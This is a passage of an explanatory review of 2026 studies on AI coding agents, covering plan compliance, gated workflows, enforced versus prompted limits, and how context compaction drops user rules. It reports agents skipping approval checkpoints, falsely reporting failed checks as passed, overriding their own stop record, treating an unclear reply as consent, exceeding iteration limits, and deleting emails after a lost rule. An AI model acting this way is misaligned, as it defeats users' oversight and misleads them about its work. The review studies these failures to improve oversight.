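*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of plans in the prompt. The researchers used SWE-agent, a research harness whose system prompt gives a four-phase plan for fixing a bug: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. They tried eight plan settings with each of four models: Devstral-small, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. The 528 tasks comprised 497 from SWE-bench Verified and 31 from the harder SWE-bench Pro. Each model attempted each task ten times, once per setting plus two repeats of the standard setting, for a total of 21,120 runs.

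Their measure of plan compliance has three parts, each with a maximum of 1:

- **Phase compliance (PPC)** is the share of planned phases that appear in the run at all.
- **Order compliance (POC)** takes the first appearance of each planned phase, finds the largest set of phases that appeared in the planned order, and divides its size by the number of planned phases.
- **Phase fidelity (PPF)** falls when the agent adds unplanned phases. It is the number of planned phases divided by the number of distinct phases in the plan and the run together.

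The overall score, PC, is the geometric mean of the three parts, (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3). In one run, the agent reproduced the bug before navigating to the code, so the four phases first appeared at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. Three of the four were in order, which made POC 0.75. The other two parts were 1, so PC was 0.91. An agent that skipped both reproduction and validation would score 0.5 on phases and on order, for a PC of 0.63.

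The score gives every phase the same weight. Suppose the survey plan is to read the codebook, write plan.md, clean the data and run the test. An agent that writes plan.md last would also score 0.91. An agent that does everything in order and adds a harmless summary at the end would score only slightly higher, at 0.93.

The table shows how the plan settings affected success on SWE-bench Verified.

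| Plan setting | Effect on tasks solved, compared with the standard plan |
|---|---|
| No plan | Fewer for all four models; a minor drop for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, a substantial one for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Reproduction removed | Fewer for all four |
| Validation removed | Far fewer for GPT-5 mini, slightly fewer for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | Slightly fewer for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small; a larger drop for DeepSeek-V3 |
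| Summary added at the end | Little change, except a large drop for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patch moved before reproduction | 196 instead of 191 for DeepSeek-V3; moderately fewer for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | More for all four |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a poor plan does more harm than no plan. With no plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often reproduced the bug without being told to, but they did so less consistently when the plan listed the other three phases and omitted reproduction. This may be because an agent treats a step missing from its plan as unnecessary, so an incomplete checklist can be risky.

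The results for DeepSeek-R1 support that conclusion less strongly. The model produced malformed tool calls in 349 tasks when the plan left out reproducing the bug, and in 413 of 497 when the plan only added a summary at the end. Asking for a final summary should not make a plan worse at fixing a bug, so the model was probably failing for reasons unrelated to the plan's quality.

Small differences in the table mean little because outcomes varied between identical runs. Over three runs with the standard plan, Devstral-small's outcome varied on 189 of the 497 tasks and DeepSeek-V3's on 174. On the tasks where the outcome was stable, the reordered plan no longer improved DeepSeek-V3's success rate, which went from 38.3% to 38%.

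Reminders still helped on the stable tasks. They raised DeepSeek-V3's compliance from about 0.8 to 0.85 on the tasks it solved and left the other models' compliance about the same. Success rose for those models too, so the reminders may have helped by bringing the agent back to the task. They also add little to the input, since repeating a 200-token plan every five steps adds only 2,000 tokens by the end of a 50-step run.

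The link between following the plan and solving the task varied by model. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan more closely on the tasks they solved, but the link was not significant for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 mini tended to follow the plan slightly less closely on the tasks it solved, because it skipped reproduction on easy bugs and kept to the plan on hard ones.

On SWE-bench Pro, compliance was 13% lower on average. All four models are well behind the best models of December 2026. A newer model with better habits would probably gain less from a standard bug-fixing plan, but nobody has repeated the experiment on newer models.

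### How agents break a prescribed order

In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) recorded what agents do when a user prescribes the steps. They based most of their 16 Java tasks on interviews with programmers about their recent work. Many tasks required the agent to announce each step or wait for approval. A language model played the user twice in each task, once neutral and once bad-tempered, for 32 runs per agent. GPT-5.4 then reviewed each run on five aspects, including instruction compliance and avoidable mistakes.

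These counts are for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in Explyt's own coding agent:

| What the reviews described | Reviews, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Skipped or merged steps, edits or tests before approval, or no stop at a required checkpoint | At least 15 |
| Required checks that the agent skipped, narrowed or wrongly reported as passed | At least 10 |
| Claims about checks that were overstated or impossible to verify | 13 |

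The counts overlap because they describe the same 32 runs, and the last count comes from a separate set of reviews. In one run, the agent jumped from step 2 to step 8. In others, it started editing during the exploration step, before the user had approved a plan, or reported success after two code checks had failed. The false reports are the worst of these for a data analyst because they hide the other breaches.

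Gemini scored 52 out of 100 for instruction compliance. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 75, the highest of the 17 combinations of model and harness, so the problem isn't limited to Gemini, although the counts cover only Gemini. Podivilov and colleagues have not published a comparison of the model's reviews with human ones, and newer models have since replaced both Gemini and Claude Opus 4.7.

In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) measured compliance with the user's constraints on a larger scale. Their benchmark has 358 tasks from 23 repositories, with 2,836 constraints on matters such as which files to change, when to test and what to report. Another 600 items concern relations between constraints, including whether the agent did one thing before another. Scripts check some items, and a language model judges the rest from the code changes and the record of the run.

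The best of 19 model and harness combinations, Claude Opus 4.8 in Cline, met 70.1% of the individual constraints but met all of them in only 19.0% of tasks. Each task had about eight constraints, so if breaches were independent, only about 6% of tasks (0.701⁸) would have none. The failures therefore cluster in some tasks, as other agent errors do.

Agents had the most trouble with relations that specified an order. On average, they satisfied 46.7% of the relations that required one step before another, compared with 58.1% of those that only required both steps. The true figure for order may be lower, because the judge sometimes accepted two steps in the wrong order.

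The 19.0% figure, on the other hand, probably understates what the agent could reasonably do. Some tasks contain two conflicting constraints and state which has priority, but an agent still fails the strict measure if it breaks the lower-priority one. Five engineers checked the constraints in 50 tasks and judged 94% of those constraints feasible. If the other 6% were spread evenly, about two in five tasks would contain at least one infeasible constraint.

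The harness can matter as much as the model. GPT-5.4-Mini passed 58.5% of all items in the harness OpenCode and 30.8% in Cline. It also solved more tasks in OpenCode. GPT-5.3-Codex solved nearly the same share of tasks in both harnesses, but its item pass rate was still 5 points lower in Cline. Zhu and colleagues did not test Claude Code or Codex, so users of those harnesses cannot assume the same rates.

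### Limits in the prompt and limits in the program

Dhruv and colleagues compared the two ends of the range on the same task, in which agents translated parts of MCFM, a particle physics program, from Fortran to C++. In the main setup, one agent wrote code and another reviewed it, for up to five cycles. They ran this loop in CodeScribe, their own program, which enforces its limits, and in Claude Code, where they stated the limits in the prompt. They also ran a Claude Code workflow with many agents working in parallel.

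| Setup | Model | Runs | Files translated per run | Cost per file | Tool calls per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, enforced limits | Opus 5 | 3 | 12–15 | $0.95–1.07 | 25–30 |
| Loop, limits in the prompt | Opus 5 | 2 | 13–15 | $1.18–1.88 | 24–40 |
| Parallel agents, limits in the prompt | Opus 5 | 1 | 15 | $2.91 | 46 |
| Loop, enforced limits | Sonnet 5 | 2 | 3 | $1.94–2.09 | 130–148 |
| Loop, limits in the prompt | Sonnet 5 | 1 | 3 | $1.12 | 40 |

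CodeScribe rejected any call that went over a limit and returned the reason to the agent, so no agent exceeded the limits. In Claude Code, agents often exceeded them, and one reached 67 iterations when the limit was 30.

Dhruv and colleagues conclude that enforced limits also made the agents more efficient. The Opus 5 runs fit that conclusion, but the Sonnet 5 runs suggest the opposite. Sonnet 5 often tried shell commands that CodeScribe did not allow, and each rejection used up an iteration. CodeScribe and Claude Code also differ in their tools and in how they reuse earlier input, and the cheaper Opus 5 run in Claude Code had notes from a previous session. The experiment shows clearly that enforced limits hold, but it has too few runs to show that they save money.

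The gate in this project was a script that read the agents' task log and a file of human approvals. It stopped an agent from starting a new group of files while three finished groups were waiting for approval, or while a waiting group contained a failed file. Agents could therefore work ahead of the approvals only by a fixed amount. Every setup used the same script, but only CodeScribe prevented the agents from editing protected files.

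To check each translated file, a script first altered it and confirmed that the benchmark result changed, which showed that the benchmark used the file. The unaltered translation then had to reproduce the original program's result. The survey's row-count check could be tested in a similar way, by deleting a row from the cleaned table and seeing whether the check fails.

Even this check missed a mistake. One Fortran file defines four levels of numerical precision. Several runs translated them as plain integers instead of C++ number types. The result passed every test because nothing else in the translated code used these definitions. The researchers noticed the difference only by comparing the files.

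### A gated workflow under audit

Abdo and Brom examined a workflow for Claude Code in which the agent runs most of the controls. It has six stages: a record of the main decision, a specification, a plan, a task list, execution and archiving. A subagent (a second agent with its own context window) reviews each document against a list of possible defects. The user then has to approve the document before the next stage starts.

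They studied all nine pieces of work they did with the final version between September and October 2026, including software, books and their own paper. In the surviving transcripts, nearly all the work was by Claude Opus 5. Reviews survive for four projects:

| Stage | Examples of what the reviewer looked for | Documents with a blocking defect at first review | Tokens for all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
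| Decision record | Two decisions in one record | 3 of 4 | 0.19 million |
| Specification | Technical claims without evidence, subjective acceptance criteria | 4 of 4 | 2.17 million |
| Plan | Steps with no check, an impossible order | 3 of 4 | 4.69 million |
| Task list | Checks that cannot run, tasks that leave a decision open | 4 of 4 | 4.09 million |
| Execution | Changes that no task had declared | 1 of 3 | 0.56 million |

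The reviewer found a blocking defect in 15 of 20 documents at first review. The 20 include one archive review with no blocking defect. The reviewer may have been too strict, because it returned a clean report in only 5 of 111 reviews even though its instructions described a clean report as the usual result. Abdo and Brom had no independent list of real defects to compare with the findings.

Each review used about 106,000 tokens on average. In the three projects with full transcripts, repeat reviews that the workflow did not require used 75.3% of the reviewer's tokens. Some of them were still useful. Of the 30 repeat reviews that followed a report with no blocking defect, six found a blocking defect in the revised document.

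During execution, the main agent gave each task to another subagent, with a list of the files that subagent was allowed to change. After each block of tasks, the main agent compared the files in the project folder with an earlier inventory. It recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. Six of the 11 came from cloud storage software, and only one came from the subagent doing the task.

The instructions required the main agent to stop after any undeclared change, but the check stopped the work in only four of the 11 cases. In one of the others, the agent recorded a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the record to a pass. The script edited the wrong line, so the stop stayed in the record, but the agent continued working.

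The human approvals had a similar weakness. The agent once asked whether to replace the figures in a chapter, took an unclear reply as consent and added four tasks. The reviewer warned that nobody had approved the tasks, but the agent edited and started them within two minutes.

The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show what the gates prevented. The subagents might have kept to their files even without the file lists. The study also cannot show whether the reviews improved the results, or whether one careful review at the end would have done as well. Abdo and Brom designed the workflow and were its only users, and Claude Code carried out much of the analysis of its own logs. The study is more convincing as a record of how controls fail, because a single transcript is enough to show that an agent can override its own check.

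### When the plan is wrong

The main objection to a strict workflow is that the person who writes the plan knows less than the agent will learn while doing the work. Liu and colleagues found some support for this in 31 cases across the four models, where an agent solved a task without a plan but failed it in every run with the standard plan. In the cases they read, the agent had written a faulty test to reproduce the bug and then kept changing the code to satisfy it. Without the plan, it skipped that test and fixed the bug, though the fix may also have come from its training data. Liu and colleagues recommend using compliance to detect problems instead of trying to maximise it.

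In ANCHOR, adding constraints raised the share of tasks solved by an average of only 0.7 percentage points. This is weak evidence that constraints do little harm, because the agents broke many of them and may have solved some tasks by doing so. The model that wrote the constraints had also seen the correct solution, so the benchmark provides little evidence about what happens when a plan is wrong.

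Podivilov and colleagues report that DeepSeek V4 Pro keeps to the required steps, while DeepSeek V4 Flash takes shortcuts and finishes more work. Their data do not support this well. In the detailed comparison, the difference in instruction compliance was far from significant (p = 0.855), and the reviewer preferred Flash's order of steps 14 times and Pro's 10 times. A separate review of avoidable mistakes did favour Pro on workflow, 14 to 4. Both models passed the formal checks in 28 of 32 runs.

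A fixed sequence can also work well. Barbaste and colleagues cite Agentless, which always locates the bug, repairs it and validates the fix, in that order. It was competitive with less constrained agents on SWE-bench Lite. Bug fixing suits a fixed sequence because the stages are much the same each time.

The objection is strongest against a workflow that fixes every action and doesn't let the plan change. A program can instead fix only the boundaries between stages and let the agent propose an amendment when it finds a problem. If the survey agent discovers a second missing-value code after the user has approved plan.md, it should be able to stop, propose a new exclusion rule and wait for approval. In Abdo and Brom's projects, agents improvised numbered amendments like this, and the users approved them. Nobody has tested whether allowing amendments works better than fixing the plan or letting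 the agent choose its own order of work.

### Where the evidence favours a fixed order

The case for a fixed order is best when several of these conditions hold:

- **The order affects what the result means.** An agent that chooses a statistical test after seeing the results cannot undo that by writing a plan afterwards. This follows from the logic of the analysis and does not depend on any benchmark.
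- **The agent tends to leave out a step that matters.** The DeepSeek models often skipped reproduction or validation without a plan, and DeepSeek-R1 lost the most when Liu and colleagues removed it. A few runs without a plan will show which steps an agent needs help with.
- **The same stages suit many similar pieces of work.** Dhruv and colleagues had 445 candidate files and could write one procedure for all of them. An open-ended exploration of a new dataset has no such procedure, and a detailed plan for it is more likely to be wrong.
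- **A program or a person can check each stage before the next one begins.** Otherwise the workflow mostly depends on the agent's own report, which is often unreliable.

If the order of steps is only a convenience, a plan in the prompt is usually enough, perhaps with reminders. In the survey project, the agent can choose whether to make the map or the table first, but a program it cannot edit should keep the results folder locked until someone has approved plan.md.

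## Keeping instructions in force through a long session

An instruction the user types at the start of a session can stop working later. The model may follow it less reliably as text accumulates after it, or the harness may remove it when it shortens the history.

### What a long input does to a model

Much of the usual advice about long inputs comes from two findings. *Lost in the Middle*, a 2024 paper, found that models made poor use of information in the middle of their input. In July 2025, Chroma reported that performance fell as the input grew, even when the input contained the relevant information. Both studies tested models that are now well out of date.

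In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a rule in the first user message of a history of about 100,000 tokens, then asked the open model gpt-oss-120b a question with two possible answers, only one of which complied with the rule. The model chose the compliant answer 59–71% of the time, depending on the kind of history, compared with 46–51% without the rule, so the rule had only a modest effect.

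When the researchers replaced the history with a short version and put the rule at the end, compliance rose to between 93.5% and 99.7%. This changed both the input's length and the rule's position, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. Putting the rule at the top made little difference to compliance in two smaller models, which were tested on one kind of history. Qwen3-30B's compliance was 45.7% with the rule and 44.5% without it.

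These models have windows of about 140,000 tokens, and stronger models may cope better. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the harness let the input grow to 160,000 tokens or to 380,000. But even 380,000 tokens is less than 40% of their windows, and the scores measured task success rather than adherence to instructions.

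The type of rule may matter too. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports detailed data on four models, most of them older. In three of the four, prohibitions lapsed sooner than requirements, and restating the rules restored compliance. The decline McMillan saw within single sessions was in compliance with a requirement, so requirements can lapse too.

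### How compaction works

Suppose the user of the survey project starts a session by typing "Don't run any significance tests until I've approved the exclusions." The rule is in the conversation but not in any file. When the window fills up, this happens:

1. The harness compares the size of the input with a threshold, typically 90–95% of the window, and starts compaction when the input reaches it.
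2. It sends the history to the model with a request for a summary. The prompt in OpenCode, an open-source harness, asks what the agent did, what it is working on, which files it is changing and what comes next. It also asks for constraints that should persist.
3. The harness starts a fresh context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. The model no longer sees the original messages.
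4. The agent carries on, and the input grows again.
5. At the next compaction, the model summarises a history that begins with the first summary. If that summary left out the rule about tests, the second one has nothing to restore it from.

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode all build later summaries on earlier ones. Codex warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

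A harness could instead keep the whole history in storage and summarise it afresh for every request, but this would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues work through an example using Claude Fable 5, priced at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Reading 800,000 tokens and writing a 100,000-token summary would cost $8 + $5 = $13, and writing the summary would take about 26 minutes at 65 tokens per second.

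Some text returns after compaction even if the summary omits it. Anthropic says that Claude Code then reloads most of its startup content and re-reads up to five files. The guide site claudefa.st, which restates Anthropic's documentation, adds that the CLAUDE.md in the project's top folder returns immediately, but a rule tied to certain files returns only when the agent next reads a matching file. So in Claude Code, the rule about significance tests would survive if it were in the top-level CLAUDE.md.

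### Other ways to free up space

Rombaut counted seven compaction strategies in the 13 agents of that study, and many harnesses combine several. These are the main options:

| Method | What the main agent still sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Summary by the model | The summary | It can omit things or get them wrong |
| Clearing old tool output | All messages and tool calls, with a placeholder for each old output | The agent may have to run a command again, and the window can still fill up |
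| Saving the full history to disk | A summary and the location of the saved file | The agent has to realise that it needs the file |
| Verbatim record | The user's messages and the agent's visible text, word for word, with shortened tool calls | Tool output and reasoning are missing |
| Subagent | The subagent's report | The report is also a summary, and the subagent may not know what the user said earlier |

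Clearing old output suits data analysis, where printed tables can fill much of the context window, and leaves the user's instructions intact. Salle and colleagues cite an experiment by Lindenbauer and colleagues in which agents using this method solved as many SWE-bench Verified tasks as agents using summaries, at lower cost. Those sessions were much shorter than the ones Salle and colleagues studied, and both methods kept the original task description in view.

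Using a subagent to read large files prevents the problem by keeping their full contents out of the main agent's context window. In Anthropic's example, the subagent reads the files in its own window and returns only a summary and a little metadata. If the user has set limits in the conversation, the main agent should include them in the subagent's task instructions.

### Why a summary cannot keep everything

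A harness has to write the summary before it is clear what the agent will need next. Tirmazi and colleagues show that this is the same as one-way communication, a standard problem in computer science. Alice knows the history and sends Bob a single message. Bob then receives a question and has to answer it from the message alone.

The summary's writer has Alice's role and its reader has Bob's, so any method for one problem also works for the other. The shortest summary that lets a reader answer a given set of questions is therefore exactly as long as the shortest message that lets Bob answer them. Known lower limits on the length of such messages apply to every summary, however good the model is.

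Suppose the agent has inspected 50,000 survey responses and excluded 400 for reasons that follow no simple rule, and the user might later ask whether any given respondent was excluded. There are at least (50,000/400)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 2²⁷⁸⁶ possible sets of 400 exclusions. If the agent's summary of the session has fewer than 2,786 bits, there are fewer possible summaries than sets, so at least two sets must share a summary. Some respondent is in one of those sets but not the other, and an agent relying only on the summary would give the same answer about that respondent in both cases and be wrong in one.

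Listing the 400 IDs at 16 bits each would take about 6,400 bits, and even a perfect summary would need more than two-fifths of that. A sentence such as "excluded 400 unreliable responses" cannot answer the question.

This limit applies only to questions the agent must answer from the summary. If the exclusions are in exclusions.csv, the agent can look them up, and the summary only has to name the file.

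Actual summaries can also fall far short of the theoretical best. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service 15,000 items and told it that it would later be asked only whether a given item was on the list. The answers were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure for such questions that sometimes gives false positives, made far fewer errors at the same size.

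The theory explains why details disappear, but not why rules do. A rule like "Don't run any significance tests until I've approved the exclusions" is short enough to fit in almost any summary, so if it disappears, it is because the model included other material instead.

### How compaction affects task scores

Salle and colleagues tested this with stronger models and longer tasks than earlier work had used. They ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in OpenCode, usually twice per task and setting. Their tasks came from three benchmarks:

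- **PaperBench:** reproduce the results of a machine learning paper (3 papers).
- **ProgramBench:** rebuild a command-line program from its documentation and a copy that the agent can run but not read (2 programs).
- **PostTrainBench:** train a small language model to do better on a given test (6 combinations of model and test).

The first experiment varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, the two GPT models averaged 15 and 28 compactions per run, and Opus about five. At the highest, all three averaged two or fewer. The scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose context windows hold about a million tokens, hardly changed. Gemini rarely needed compaction, so its results provide little evidence about compaction's effect.

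GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, did worse on PaperBench when its context was compacted early, scoring 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. Its ProgramBench score stayed roughly flat, and the PostTrainBench results were too variable to support a conclusion for any model. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries or have had more training in continuing from them, but their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

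The researchers then compared five methods at the 160,000-token threshold. None did measurably better than a plain summary written by the working model, and some did worse with particular models on PaperBench:

| Change from the plain summary | Effect on PaperBench score |
|---|---|
| Clear old tool output as well | Little change for any model |
| Save the full history to a file as well | Little change for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4; GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 |
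| Remove the agent's earlier reasoning first | GPT-5.4 fell from 0.59 to 0.43; no loss for the other two |
| Have Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summary | No clear change for Opus 4.6; GPT-5.3-Codex lost 0.20, ending at 0.18, and GPT-5.4 lost 0.16, ending at 0.43 |

Each PaperBench figure comes from about six runs, two for each of three papers, so a modest benefit or loss could have gone unnoticed. The scores also exclude runs that produced no valid submission. The larger losses are still a good reason to test a cheaper summariser with the model that will use its summaries.

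Salle and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the stronger models coped so well because the goal in these benchmarks never changes and the agent's work is on disk. After compaction, the agent can recover most of what it needs by reading its own files. They call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly". An agent working on a survey analysis with saved scripts and tables can recover in the same way, but those files won't include anything the user said only in the conversation.

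### Which rules disappear from summaries

The first message in ProgramBench contains three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Salle and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 check whether each summary still stated them. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints.

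The models differed greatly:

| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of 3 | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

These differences probably exaggerate the average rise from one missing rule to two. The GPT models compacted far more often than Opus, so they account for more of the late summaries, and they dropped more rules from the start. Some accumulation is still likely, since a rule omitted from one summary is hard to recover in the next.

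The check seems sound. One of the researchers labelled 110 summaries without seeing the model's verdicts, and the labels mostly matched the verdicts. In 16 of the 21 disagreements, the model counted a rule as present when the researcher did not, so the true losses may be slightly larger.

An agent does not necessarily break a rule that is missing from its summary. Some agents did break the ProgramBench rules, but they started doing so before the first compaction, so the summaries cannot have caused it.

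To see what happens when a user steers the work, Salle and colleagues examined 44 real Claude Code sessions from the SWE-chat dataset. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and a second step checked whether the next summary conveyed them. Overall, 81% survived. (A judge from another model family put the figure at 75.5%.)

Summaries dropped 6.2% of feature requests, compared with 35.9% of process instructions, such as "pause for review between phases", and 36.8% of limits on what the agent may change or do. The last two groups are fairly small, so their exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between them and feature requests is large.

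This pattern is unfortunate for an analyst. The agent will probably retain "Make a table of average income by region", and if it didn't, it could still see that the table was unfinished. "Don't run any tests until I've approved the exclusions" is more likely to be lost because it is both a process instruction and a limit, and the agent couldn't recover it from anything in the project folder.

### Why one study found 81% survival and another 17%

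Wang and colleagues found that only 17% of users' rules survived compaction. They wrote 15 rules, added each to 50 long histories of three kinds (chat, tool use and web research), and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the shortened history still contained the rule. A human labelled 50 of the results and agreed with GPT-5.4 on all 50.

The 17% is a simple average over eight compaction setups and three kinds of history, and it hides large differences:

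| Compaction setup | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Delete less informative words (LLMLingua-2) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, general prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, general prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompt with a section for constraints | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
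| GPT-5.4-mini, general prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompt with a section for constraints | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The first two setups do not use a language model to write a summary, and the first could hardly keep a rule from the start of a long history. Excluding these two setups, the open models averaged 9% and GPT-5.4-mini averaged 50%. So the choice of model accounts for a good part of the gap between the two studies, though GPT-5.4-mini also worked with longer histories.

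Survival rates also depend on the mix of rules. Feature requests made up more than a third of the SWE-chat constraints and nearly always survived. The process instructions and limits in those sessions, which are closer to Wang and colleagues' rules, survived about 64% of the time. Wang and colleagues also found that process rules tended to survive least.

A rule's position explains some of the remaining losses. The main experiment put each rule at the very start, whereas real users give instructions throughout a session. When gpt-oss-120b summarised the tool-use histories with the constraints section, it kept 36% of rules from the start, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end. Keeping the history short also helped. With some setups, about 90% of rules survived in histories of 10,000 tokens.

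The chat histories were also partly artificial. To make them long enough, the researchers joined an average of 128 separate conversations on similar topics, and a summariser could reasonably treat a rule from the first one as out of date. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because none of the open setups kept more than 28.6% of 126 rules that occurred naturally in GitHub issues. No experiment has varied all these factors together, so exactly how much each one contributes is unknown.

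Wang and colleagues also showed that losing a rule during compaction can lead an agent to break it. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, but to do nothing until told. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 of them when sent a message such as "continue". This happened in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had left out the rule, and in two of the 25 where the summary had kept it.

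Restating the rule after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have happened because a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional emails and spam.

A better summary prompt helped, but the summaries still lost most of the rules. On the chat histories, an explicit request to preserve every lasting rule raised the survival rate from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B. Keeping the rules out of the summary altogether worked much better. A small model read each user message as it arrived and copied any lasting rule to a list, which the harness added after the summary. This preserved 90–95% of the rules and raised compliance from about 54% to 93–96%.

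### When the agent forgets its own plan

Compaction can also remove the agent's own decisions. Woolford and Suzuki (2026) studied one such case in *Wait...what was I doing?*, from a session with the model Qwen3.8-27B in the Pi harness. The user complained that text copied from the terminal contained stray line breaks. The agent worked out that it could intercept Pi's copy function, but compaction happened before it wrote the code. Afterwards, it built a workaround and told the user that its original approach was impossible.

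The researchers restarted the session many times from the moment before compaction and counted how often the agent carried out its original plan:

| What the agent had to work from | Model | Runs that kept the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, no compaction | Qwen3.8-27B | 15 of 15 |
| Verbatim record, with a search tool that covers earlier reasoning | Qwen3.8-27B | 24 of 35 |
| Verbatim record, with a search tool that leaves out reasoning | Qwen3.8-27B | 40 of 70 |
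| Pi's default summary | Qwen3.8-27B | 13 of 35 |
| Verbatim record, with a search tool that leaves out reasoning | GPT-6.1 Terra | 14 of 20 |
| Pi's default summary | GPT-6.1 Terra | 0 of 20 |

The agent had stated its decision only in its reasoning, which Pi does not show to the summariser. The verbatim record also omitted the reasoning, but it kept the remarks and tool calls that followed from the decision, and these often led the agent back to the plan.

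The summaries also added false claims. With Qwen, 26 of 35 summaries stated flatly that intercepting the copy function was impossible. Some agents then treated this as their own finding, and one wrote "Confirmed". With Terra, all 20 summaries described the earlier work as a finished investigation that had found no way to do it.

The result comes from one decision in one session, and Woolford and Suzuki designed the verbatim method themselves. However, they registered their hypotheses in advance, and the models that scored the runs were not told which method each had used. The size of the advantage may not carry over to other tasks, but the failure could easily occur in an analysis. If the agent checks the survey weights and decides to use them, a summary that calls them "possibly unreliable" could lead it to compute unweighted averages an hour later.

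Saving the whole history helps only if the agent searches it for the right thing. In the 35 runs with the full search tool, agents made 37 searches. Of these, 29 were for exact tool output and only eight were about the design or earlier decisions. Six of those eight returned the original plan, and five of the six runs kept it. A short file of decisions that the agent reads after every compaction would probably work better than a long transcript, though nobody has compared them.

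### When to compact

Summarizing at a fixed threshold can interrupt the agent halfway through a stage, when it still needs the details. At the end of a stage, the summary can often replace those details with a conclusion, because there are fewer questions about the old material that the agent might still have to answer.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCompact*, trained a small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, to compact when it had finished a stage, such as locating a bug. A stronger model first corrected its timing, its summaries and its next steps. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for solving the task. These are the success rates on SWE-bench Verified:

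| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full history, 256,000-token window | 30.4% |
| Forced compaction at 16,000 tokens | 28.8% |
| Instructions on when to compact, no training | 31.7% |
| Trained on corrected examples | 32.2% |
| Corrected examples, then reinforcement learning | 39.6% |

The full history always fit in the context window, so the gains did not come from avoiding overflow. Old searches and failed attempts may distract a model even when there is room for them. But most of the improvement came with reinforcement learning, which also trained the model to fix bugs. The trained model solved fewer tasks when the researchers ignored its compaction calls, so compaction contributed to the nine-point gain but probably did not account for all of it.

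A user cannot train the model this way, and asking the agent to choose when to compact may not work. In early tests, the untrained model rarely compacted before it had to, even when the prompt included rules for compacting. In Claude Code, the user can instead run `/compact` at the end of a stage. Given Salle and colleagues' results, the timing may make little difference to the success of a strong model with a large context window. The main benefit of running the command manually would be that the user is there to check the summary.

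### A procedure for long sessions

The evidence supports some of the following steps better than others, and nobody has tested them together.

| Step | In the survey project | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep lasting rules in a file that the harness reloads | Put "no significance tests before the user approves exclusions.csv" in the top-level instruction file | Wang and colleagues tested a similar separate list, but not an instruction file |
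| Write progress and decisions to disk as they happen | Keep a file called decisions.md | Indirect: agents recovered well in benchmarks where their work was on disk |
| Restate the limits at each stage | Repeat the rule about tests when cleaning ends, and again after compaction | Tested: deletions fell from 30 to 13 in 100 sessions, and reminders also helped with plans |
| Compact at the end of a stage | Run `/compact` after cleaning, before calculating the averages | Tested only with a small model trained to do it |
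| Check the summary | Compare it with the instruction file and decisions.md | Untested |

An entry in decisions.md should include the reason for the decision and what the agent checked, so that a later summary cannot easily reopen the question:

```
- Use the weight column for all averages. The sample has too many
  older people. check_weights.py found no missing or negative weights.
- The user has NOT yet approved exclusions.csv.
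```

The second line matters because a summary could present the exclusions as finished work. The instruction file should tell the agent to read decisions.md after each compaction.

Other harnesses may not reload the same files that Claude Code does. The user can check by compacting a short trial session and asking the agent which rules apply.

A summary is worth checking for missing rules, approvals that the user never gave, and claims that something is impossible or already confirmed. The user can correct any errors in the next message, before the agent builds on them. Even a correct summary is not enough to enforce a limit that the agent must never break. The emails in Wang and colleagues' experiment would have been safe if the agent had received a delete tool only after the user gave approval.

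## Setting up a multi-step data analysis

Data analysis often lacks tests that would catch a wrong bug fix, and an early mistake can carry unnoticed into every later step, so the setup has to include checks.

### Wrong answers that look right

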